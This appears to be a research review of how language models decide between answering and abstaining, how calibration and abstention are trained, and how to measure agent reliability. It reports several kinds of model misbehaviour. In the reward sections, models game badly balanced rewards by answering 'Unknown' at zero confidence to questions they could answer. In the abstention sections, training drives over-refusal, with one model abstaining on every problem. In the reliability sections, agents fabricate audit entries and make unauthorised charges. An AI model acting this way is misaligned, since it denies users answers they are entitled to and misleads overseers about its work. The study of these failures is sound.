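The arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. Haiku declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. In these examples, the signal reflects familiarity with the person more than knowledge of the answer.

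This evidence comes from a few prompts and one model. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model begins its reply, it gives each possible next word a score. The researchers took the highest score for any word that would begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score for any word that would begin an admission of ignorance. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the difference matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

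In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was lower for the unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, where 50% would be chance. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models would answer those.

To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block, the components that make up a transformer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed every gate towards open, and in a separate run towards closed. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up about 5% of a typical network. In all ten models, the push towards answering built up over the first four-fifths of the layers, and the push towards abstaining came mostly after that. They conclude that this correction often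 arrives late and is too weak.

Strengthening the correction by amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold did not improve the models' judgement. The models answered 20% of unanswerable questions instead of 30%, but they also declined 42% of answerable ones instead of 32%. The components' labels are only approximate, since removing those labelled as favouring answers made the models answer more often. This removal also damaged the separation between answerable and unanswerable questions much more than removing the abstaining components did, so much of the useful information may lie in the components that support an answer. That would fit the account of Haiku, in which the model declines by default until it recognises something.

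A small separate network that read only these components made better decisions than the models. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models, and needless refusals fell from 32% to 13%. These averages imply that it would still choose to answer about 25% of the unanswerable questions, down from 30%, so most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals. A network that read an equal number of randomly chosen components did no better than the models. An older detector that reads the model's full internal state reached 79%, so the signal can also be read without locating the circuit.

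The improvement carried over to two new question sets, where it averaged about 7 points. It also appeared in two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters, when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on them. But all the questions that called for abstention were unanswerable, for example because a necessary document was missing. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what PGGB stands for. They also took their main measurement before the first word of the reply, so it misses doubt that arises during a long chain of thought.

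### Paying for an admission

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives a model no reason to act on such a signal. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question: 3 are right, 9 are wrong and 4 are "I don't know". GRPO, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group, then assigns these advantages:

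| Attempt | Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 | Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.08 | +1.76 |
| "I don't know" | −0.48 | +0.48 |
| Wrong | −0.48 | −0.80 |

The usual reward makes admissions of not knowing and wrong answers less likely by the same amount. The new reward makes admissions more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones. In effect, it trains the model to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, and otherwise to admit that it doesn't know.

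The developer has to set that threshold before training, although the right one depends on the stakes. Users also can't tell how doubtful an answer is if it clears the threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid a fixed threshold by having the model state its confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. If $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

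$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

The model earns a point for being right and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome, which is the Brier penalty that weather forecasters use. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model's average reward is highest when it states $q = p$, because any other value lowers the reward below $p^2$. If it has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

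The reward still favors accuracy, because a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of $p^2$, which rises with $p$. If the model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and one with a 30% chance, its expected reward is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Giving a bad answer in order to be well calibrated would therefore lower its expected reward.

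This depends on the balance between the two parts of the reward. If the reward includes only the squared-gap penalty and no point for being right, a model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right scores $-p(1-p)$ on average. That is −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance, whereas a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores zero. If the reward includes the point for being right but doubles the penalty, the honest model averages $p(2p-1)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 50%. The absurd answer then scores higher on every question the model would probably get wrong.

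Tan, Lin and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026) that models do learn to exploit badly balanced rewards. They trained models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters with a range of rewards. The table shows the percentage of right answers for Qwen2.5-3B on questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed.

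| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point for a right answer only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Point minus the squared gap | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Point minus twice the squared gap | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Minus the squared gap, no point | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave up more than half of the right answers it could have given to hard questions but only about a sixth of those to easy ones, as the formula predicts. Some models trained with such rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These models could have answered many of the questions, so the reply did not always mean that they lacked the answer.

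The formula does not predict the size of the effect. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A different reward, which is safe according to the same paper's theory, lowered accuracy on the second set's easy problems from 53% to 33%. Even when honesty provably maximises the reward, training may not produce an honest policy.

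### What honest confidence looks like after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the balanced reward on 20,000 questions about documents, and compared it with the same model rewarded only for correct answers. The two models were about equally accurate, at 62.1% with the balanced reward and 63.0% without it, but their calibration errors were 0.03 and 0.37. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with calibration errors of 0.10 and 0.26 and almost no difference in accuracy.

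The new reward improved calibration more than written reflection on uncertainty did. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

Although well calibrated, the model was only moderately good at spotting its own errors. Given a right and a wrong answer to the document questions, it was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the conventionally trained model. A user who relied on its confidence would still often trust the wrong answer. The researchers also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. It did nearly as well, at 66%, with a calibration error of 0.07, but running two large models doubles the computing cost.

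On some questions, a list of possibilities is more useful than one answer with a low percentage. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with fever who was coughing up blood, a version of Qwen3-8B trained this way suggested tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a set of such cases, its three suggestions included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its leading suggestion was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

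### Training models to decline

In three experiments from 2026, researchers trained models to abstain outright. Huang and colleagues used a version of GRPO in which the model attempts each question 16 times, and the reward for answering "I don't know" depends on the other 15 attempts. Abstaining earns a point if none of them is right and loses a point otherwise. The model also writes a short judgement of its draft before the final answer, and earns a separate reward when that judgement is correct. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and also tested them on other subjects.

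In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. In one of their unanswerable examples, the model must find the value of $x^2 + y$, but $y$ is never defined. The model earns a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" to such a question, and 1 if it also correctly explains what is missing.

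Before this stage, Liang and colleagues had the model imitate 4,600 examples written by a larger model. Their finished model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 9.4% for the original, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of cases, compared with 0.6%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the original model's refusal rate to 59.2%. The original model therefore already had much of the ability to spot defective questions, and the examples mainly showed it how to respond.

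Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain how a simple reward for abstaining can push a model towards abstaining on everything, including problems it can solve. Suppose abstaining earns 0.4 and the model solves 10% of its training problems. Always abstaining then earns four times as much as always trying. Once the model almost never tries, it has almost no successes to learn from, so further training cannot easily reverse the habit. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 ended up abstaining on its entire training set.

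Their solution is to maximise a different quantity. If $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how cautious the model should be, training maximises

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{right}) + c\,\log P(\text{not wrong})$$

With the logarithm, raising the chance of being right from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore still strongly pushes a model that has almost stopped attempting answers to start again. Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model at five levels of caution at once, each with its own prompt instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing".

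The table compares each trained model with a close counterpart that had little or no incentive to abstain. For Huang and colleagues, the counterpart is Qwen2.5-7B trained to judge its drafts but not to abstain; for Liang and colleagues, it is their model trained without unanswerable questions; and for Arora and colleagues, it is the same model given the least cautious instruction. The figures are percentages of all questions in each test, and every question has an answer.

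| Experiment and test | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, school mathematics | 85.2 → 85.0 | 14.8 → 8.8 | 0 → 6.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, competition mathematics | 51.2 → 50.9 | 48.8 → 32.6 | 0 → 16.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, answerable questions | 67.5 → 57.2 | 32.0 → 22.4 | 0.5 → 20.4 |
| Arora and colleagues, AIME competition problems | 3.1 points lower | 79.1 → 8.9 | at least 73 afterwards |

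The first two rows are the best evidence that training can make abstention selective, because wrong answers fell substantially while right answers barely changed. The change on AIME was larger, but the cautious model answered at most about 27% of the problems, and around a third of its answers were still wrong. This caution is of little use to someone who wants an attempt at every problem, though the same model can also follow the less cautious instructions.

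Huang and colleagues report a 58% to 72% reduction in what they call a hallucination proxy, the share of wrong drafts that the model judged reliable. The share of questions answered wrongly fell by nearly half, from about 35% for the untrained models to 19%, averaged over both models and all four tests.

The proxy can even improve while the answers get worse. When the researchers trained the model to reflect on its draft three times instead of once, the proxy improved from 11% to 6% on school mathematics. But the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 77.9%, and the published figures imply that the share it answered wrongly rose from 8.8% to 10.5%.

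A model rewarded for caution in Minesweeper also completed more boards. Players of the game uncover squares on a grid and lose if they hit a mine. Arora and colleagues gave the model part of the reward for avoiding mines, even if it left the board unfinished. It completed 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model rewarded only for finishing. The researchers suggest that avoiding early risks kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

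### Refusals that miss their target

Training a model to abstain can reduce its right answers. Liang and colleagues' model gave about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 answerable questions than the version trained without unanswerable ones, but also about 10 fewer right answers. The added refusals therefore did little to separate questions the model would have got wrong from those it would have got right. A penalty for declining answerable questions limited the loss of right answers. Without it, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions instead of 20.4%, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%.

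That penalty also encourages a model to guess when it can't solve an answerable question, because a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. The training usefully rewards recognising defective questions, but it discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know the answer to a sound one. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the reward on whether any of the model's own attempts succeeds.

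A model can also learn to say it cannot answer without being able to identify why. When Liang and colleagues left out the training stage in which the model imitates written examples, it still declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of cases. Models trained with and without that stage would have scored almost equally on an evaluation that counted only refusals.

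Huang and colleagues tested whether their model refused the right questions by giving it 64 attempts at each one. On competition mathematics, about one in five refusals were on questions it solved at least once in those attempts. Solving a problem once in 64 attempts may be luck, so refusing such a question was not necessarily a mistake. The model also tried to answer about a third of the questions it never solved.

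A prompt can make models refuse indiscriminately, without any training. *I-CALM* reports that telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of obscure factual questions they answered to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. Its refusals were better targeted when the prompt stated the payoffs, asked for its confidence and added principles of honest communication. It then withheld 64% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones. Withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence did slightly better, at 66% and 18%.

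### New subjects and larger models

A model that learns to admit what it does not know on mathematics problems also needs to do so on questions about history and medicine. The evidence that this happens is encouraging but limited. Damani and colleagues trained a model on document questions, then measured an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other test sets. This was lower than the 0.46 with the usual reward and the 0.40 before any training, but it was seven times the model's error on the kind of question it was trained on. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

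Huang and colleagues' training method transferred reasonably well from school mathematics to yes-or-no questions that need common sense. Qwen2.5-7B answered 21.6% of these questions wrongly, compared with 29.7% for the version that did not learn to abstain, and its share of right answers was only about a percentage point lower. Arora and colleagues' mathematics model, at its most cautious setting, also did better on AbstentionBench than a standard Qwen3 model of the same size. It scored 0.68 against 0.59 on a measure that combines how often its abstentions were warranted with how often it abstained when it should have.

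Liang and colleagues found a weaker effect on an unseen test. The share of unanswerable questions their model refused rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, compared with a 59-point rise on the researchers' own test, which resembled the training data. Imitation can also reduce accuracy on other subjects. When Damani and colleagues started their mathematics training with 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, they got their best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

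These training experiments all used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and no one appears to have published a comparable experiment at frontier scale. Anthropic says it fine-tunes Haiku to avoid guessing, and GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions on SimpleQA suggest that OpenAI does something similar. But without copies of these models from before and after this training, outsiders can't tell how much it helps or how many right answers it prevents.

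One reason to expect the methods to carry over is that, in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the larger model in each family generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better. But general ability isn't enough by itself. On the unseen test that Liang and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1 answered 83.4% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 9.1% of the unanswerable ones, fewer than any other model they tested.

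Most of the experiments also end with a single short answer that a program can mark. Today's frontier models spend hours on software projects, where admitting failure may mean undoing a change, handing over the task or reporting that one part doesn't work. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or other long tasks, and they note that a suitable way to stop can be hard to specify and may vary greatly with the kind of work.

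## How to tell greater reliability from rarer errors

A model whose error rate falls from 5% to 1% has improved, but its remaining errors may be as confident, as unpredictable and as harmful as the old ones. If nothing signals which answers are wrong, a user who wants to catch every error still has to check every answer. To judge whether the model has become more reliable, testers need to know what kind of errors it makes as well as how many.

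Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated reliability as more than an average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts their approach to language models. It measures four things: consistency between attempts, robustness to small changes, predictability of failures, and safety, defined only as how much harm the failures do.

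### Errors with and without a warning

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong. Model A marks 100 of its answers as doubtful, and these include 40 of the 50 wrong ones. Model B never expresses doubt. Both models are wrong 5% of the time, but they differ in their *error rate among confident answers*:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers without a warning}}{\text{all answers without a warning}}$$

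For A this is 10/900, or 1.1%, and for B it is 50/1,000, or 5%. A user with time to check 100 answers would find 40 errors by checking the ones A marked, but only about five by checking B's answers at random. If a new version of B got only 20 questions wrong but still gave no warnings, it would produce twice as many confident wrong answers as A.

Flagging four errors in five isn't impressive if the model flags most of its answers. A model that got 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and flagged 800 at random would also catch about 40 of the errors. About 10 of the 200 unflagged answers would still be wrong, which is the same 5% error rate as in the full set.

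The result also depends on how doubtful a model has to be before it gives a warning. The *curve of error against coverage* shows what happens at every possible setting. Testers rank the answers by the model's confidence, keep only the most confident ones, and measure the error rate among those. The share they keep is the coverage. The curves for A and B might look like this:

| Coverage | Model A, share wrong | Model B, share wrong |
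|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 5% |

A company that can accept an error rate of 1.5% could let A answer 90% of the questions alone and send the rest to a person. It could not do this with B at any confidence threshold, because B's confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right.

The curve depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration. A model that gives 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its curve is flat. A model that gives 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one is poorly calibrated, but withholding answers below 55% would remove all its errors.

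Rabanser and colleagues asked models acting as *agents*, which use tools to carry out tasks, to rate their confidence after each task, and plotted such curves for them. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, most models could lower their error rate somewhat by withholding their least confident answers. On a simulated airline help desk, most curves looked no better than random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their failures.

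Artificial Analysis condenses the whole curve into one number, the Decision Score, for models that choose from fixed options and give each a probability. If $p$ is the probability of the chosen option, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$50 \times \bigl(1 + c - (p-c)^2\bigr)$$

This is the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. It equals the average result over every threshold $t$ when a right answer earns 100 points, a wrong answer earns 0, and passing the question on earns $100t$. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5, a wrong one at 90% scores 9.5, and a wrong one at 30% scores 45.5.

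### Random slips and fixed failures

A model that is right 98% of the time may slip at random on any question, or it may always fail on the same 2% of questions. To tell these patterns apart, testers have to ask the same question more than once. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\theta)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \theta^k$$

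Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. Testers average both over the questions. With ten attempts per question, the two patterns give:

| Pattern | Right per attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips on every question | 98% | almost 100% | 82% |
| The same 2% of questions always fail | 98% | 98% | 98% |

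In both cases, someone who asks ten *different* questions gets ten right answers about 82% of the time, so a benchmark that asks each question once can't distinguish them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only the single-attempt success rate, often from one run.

The two measures suit different uses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces pass@k to a paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. One success in many attempts is valuable when writing code because tests can pick out a working program. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where the first answer goes straight to the customer.

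In practice, testers run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and estimate both figures from the possible groups of $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 8 of 10 runs succeed, 28 of the 45 pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is about 62%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark that runs each of its 507 business tasks 20 times.

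Real models show a mix of the two patterns. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks. Each task required the model to complete a spreadsheet from a company's records, and the model passed only if it met every criterion on a list. The counts in the last three columns follow from the published pass@8 and pass^8.

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed all 8 runs | Passed some | Passed none |
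|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 20 tasks | 19 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0 tasks | 26 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 8 tasks | 12 | 25 |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini passed all eight runs on eight of the tasks, while Kimi didn't pass all eight on any task. Gemini is therefore the better choice for an employer who can find out which tasks it handles reliably. Kimi is better if somebody can check the results and rerun failed tasks, because it passed at least once on 26 tasks, compared with 20 for Gemini. Passing all eight runs doesn't prove that a task is safe to hand over, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each run would pass all eight 43% of the time.

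Running a model several times and voting on the answers helps against random slips, but not against errors that recur on every attempt. Those require giving the model the missing fact, a better tool or more training, or sending that kind of question to a person. Auditors found, for example, that some agents filled in a section from whatever documents they had when the required ones were missing, a problem that running the task again would not fix because the documents would still be missing.

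Fixed failures are easier to map in advance, since they often cluster by type of work. Across all the models, the average pass rate was 95% for checking that journal entries were complete and 4% for accounts receivable. But fixed failures make agreement between attempts a misleading measure of reliability. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, points out that agreement is the sum of pass^k and the share of cases on which every attempt gives the same wrong answer. If a model always gets 80 of 100 cases right, always gives the same wrong verdict on 8 and varies on the other 12, its attempts agree on 88%, but it is consistently right on only 80%.

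### Rewording and irrelevant changes

A reliable model should also give the same answer when a user phrases the question differently or a database lists the same facts in another order. Rabanser and colleagues measure this robustness by dividing accuracy after such a change by accuracy before it, and cap the result at 1. A model that gets 90 of 100 tasks right with the original wording and 81 with a paraphrase has a robustness of 0.9.

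This ratio can miss errors that depend on wording. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings but fails on a different ten each time, the ratio is a perfect 1, although the wording decided the outcome of 20 questions. The share of questions the model gets right in every wording, here 80%, would reveal these errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind that combines repeated runs with related versions of each question.

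Artificial Analysis also checks whether the model's confidence is stable. Its Symmetry Score for a question is 0 if the model's preferred option changes when testers move or reword the options or negate the question. Otherwise the score is 1 minus the variation in the option's probability, measured above chance. With four options, a probability that moves between 90% and 75% gives a score of 0.8. The score doesn't depend on whether the preferred option is right, so it needs an accuracy figure beside it.

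### Weighting errors by harm

An error rate counts a misnamed folder and a deleted database equally. To include severity, testers can assign each error a cost, add up the costs and divide by the number of answers. Suppose one model makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and each error costs $10 to fix, for an average of $0.50 per answer. Another model makes ten errors in 1,000 answers, nine costing $10 each and one costing $20,000. Its error rate is a fifth of the first model's, but its errors cost an average of $20.09 per answer, about forty times as much.

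Many harms have no obvious price. Rabanser and colleagues therefore have a language model judge whether an agent broke a rule, such as one against unauthorised changes, and how badly. They give violations of low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and define safety as

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

The score depends heavily on how violations are weighted. Four minor violations in 100 tasks give a score of 0.99, and so does one severe violation, but few companies would accept one deleted database to avoid four small mistakes. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

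### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of its instructions, and in separate runs made tools fail 20% of the time. Their twelve metrics divide as follows:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main findings |
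|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, cost | Agents often fail on tasks they have solved; they choose similar actions but vary the order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Most agents cope with the first two; rewording still affects some models badly |
| Predictability | Calibration, separating success from failure, Brier score | Calibration has improved; separation has improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA |
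| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how severely | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions, using the Brier score for predictability. It improved moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning ones, but the gain was smaller than their gain in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

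Agents gave different results on repeated runs even with the randomness setting at zero, where the models allowed that setting. Rounding differences and changes in server load can be enough to change what an agent does.

The study's main finding, that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, is less certain than these individual results. Accuracy and the reliability score use different scales, so a ten-point rise in one isn't equivalent to the same rise in the other. Most models already had near-perfect scores for coping with tool failures and format changes, which left little room for improvement. Two-thirds of the consistency score concerns how an agent works and what it costs, which matters to an auditor or a budget manager but much less to someone who only wants a right answer.

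The outcome part of the consistency score is as high for a task failed every time as for one solved every time. For a task with success rate $\hat p$ over the five runs, it is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, which equals 1 at both 0% and 100%. The researchers designed it this way to separate consistency from ability, so a rise in consistency can come from more frequent failures.

One objection to this approach is that sufficiently accurate models will be reliable anyway, since a model that is never wrong is trivially consistent and has no errors to warn about. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, argue that accuracy alone would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% to make a model reliable enough for unsupervised high-stakes work. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their reliability trend would reach 100% in three years, but they doubt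 it because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

### How many trials it takes

Rare errors are hard to measure. If a model has an error rate $p$, the chance that it makes no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

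because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, and showing 99.999% accuracy takes about 300,000. A single error among the 30,000 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

Comparing models also takes more questions as errors become rarer. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 questions per model, and distinguishing 0.02% from 0.01% takes about 235,000. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Proving this through test flights alone would take three billion hours, too many to fly before an aircraft enters service, so engineers also analyse how each system can fail and how likely each failure is.

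Repeating the same questions can't always replace asking new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty from repeated runs from the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, the variance of the measured success rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\text{average of } \theta(1-\theta)}{N}\right)$$

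where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success probability $\theta$ between tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. Take 100 questions with ten runs each and a model that is right 98% of the time. If its slips are random, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. If it always fails on the same questions, the standard error is 1.4 points however many runs the testers add.

The same limit applies to the 3/n rule. A test of 30,000 error-free trials might consist of 300 questions asked 100 times each. That is good evidence against random slips on those 300 questions, but it shows only that questions the model always gets wrong make up less than about 1% (3/300) of all such questions. This bound also assumes that the 300 questions are a fair sample, and Milletarì and Kundu stress that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

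### Other reasons an error rate can change

A *change in difficulty* can hide an improvement or create the appearance of one. In this invented example, a new model is better than the old one on both easy and hard questions:

| Model and use | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900, 2% wrong | 100, 20% wrong | 3.8% |
| New model, same questions | 900, 1% wrong | 100, 12% wrong | 2.1% |
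| New model, harder work | 500, 1% wrong | 500, 12% wrong | 6.5% |

Users who trust the new model with harder work see more errors than before, even though it is better at everything. An easier test can make an unchanged model look improved. Rabanser and colleagues expect testers to keep making harder benchmarks as models improve, so scores from different years will remain hard to compare. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the old and new models the same questions and reporting results for easy and hard ones separately.

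*Leaked questions* lower the measured error rate without making the model more reliable on other questions. If a model is normally wrong 10% of the time but has memorised the answers to 30% of a test, its measured error rate is 7%. Agents can also look up a published test's answers online. New or private questions and tests that generate fresh versions of each task reduce both problems.

*Blanket abstention* also reduces errors. A model that declines half of all questions at random makes half as many mistakes, but the error rate among its answers stays the same, so its curve of error against coverage is flat. The Decision Score limits the benefit of abstaining, because a zero-confidence answer scores 50 whether it is right or wrong.

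Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve, because even a perfect model is marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Earlier research had found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, because some answers that had been counted as overconfident were in fact right.

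The *amount of reasoning* can also explain a difference between models. Huang, Babu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed 24% of its auditing runs at the lowest effort setting and 71% at the highest, while the cost per run rose from $1.32 to $8.27. At medium effort it passed 44%, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% at its own medium setting, so a ranking can depend on which settings the testers chose.

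### Whether people keep checking

The harm an error does also depends on whether anybody notices it. If a model is wrong with probability $e$ and the user catches a share $d$ of its errors, the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is $e(1-d)$. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the user checks less carefully and catches 20% of the errors instead of 80%. Unnoticed errors then fall only from 1% of answers to 0.8%.

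Studies summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) suggest that operators check automated systems less as failures become rarer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, though they still did worse than people doing the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure.

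Lost attention may not fully explain why users check less. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. Checking less can also be a sensible choice. When 5% of answers are wrong, a user finds an average of one error in every 20 checks, but when 0.1% are wrong, it takes about 1,000 checks to find one. Catching a harmless error isn't worth that much time, but catching a wrong drug dose may be.

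The effort of making a correction and the model's apparent confidence both affect how carefully people check AI output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This saves time if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but confident wrong answers then get the least scrutiny.

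AI advice can also suppress people's own doubts. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which access to AI advice reduced the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Much of the advice must have been wrong for accuracy to fall so far, so the experiment shows the effect of misleading advice rather than the average effect of using a model.

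More reliable tools can still leave people better off overall. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people with highly reliable aids were faster and more accurate than those with less reliable ones. It notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect perfection and react strongly to the first mistake. The review also says that an aid may do more harm than good if its reliability is below about 70% to 75%.

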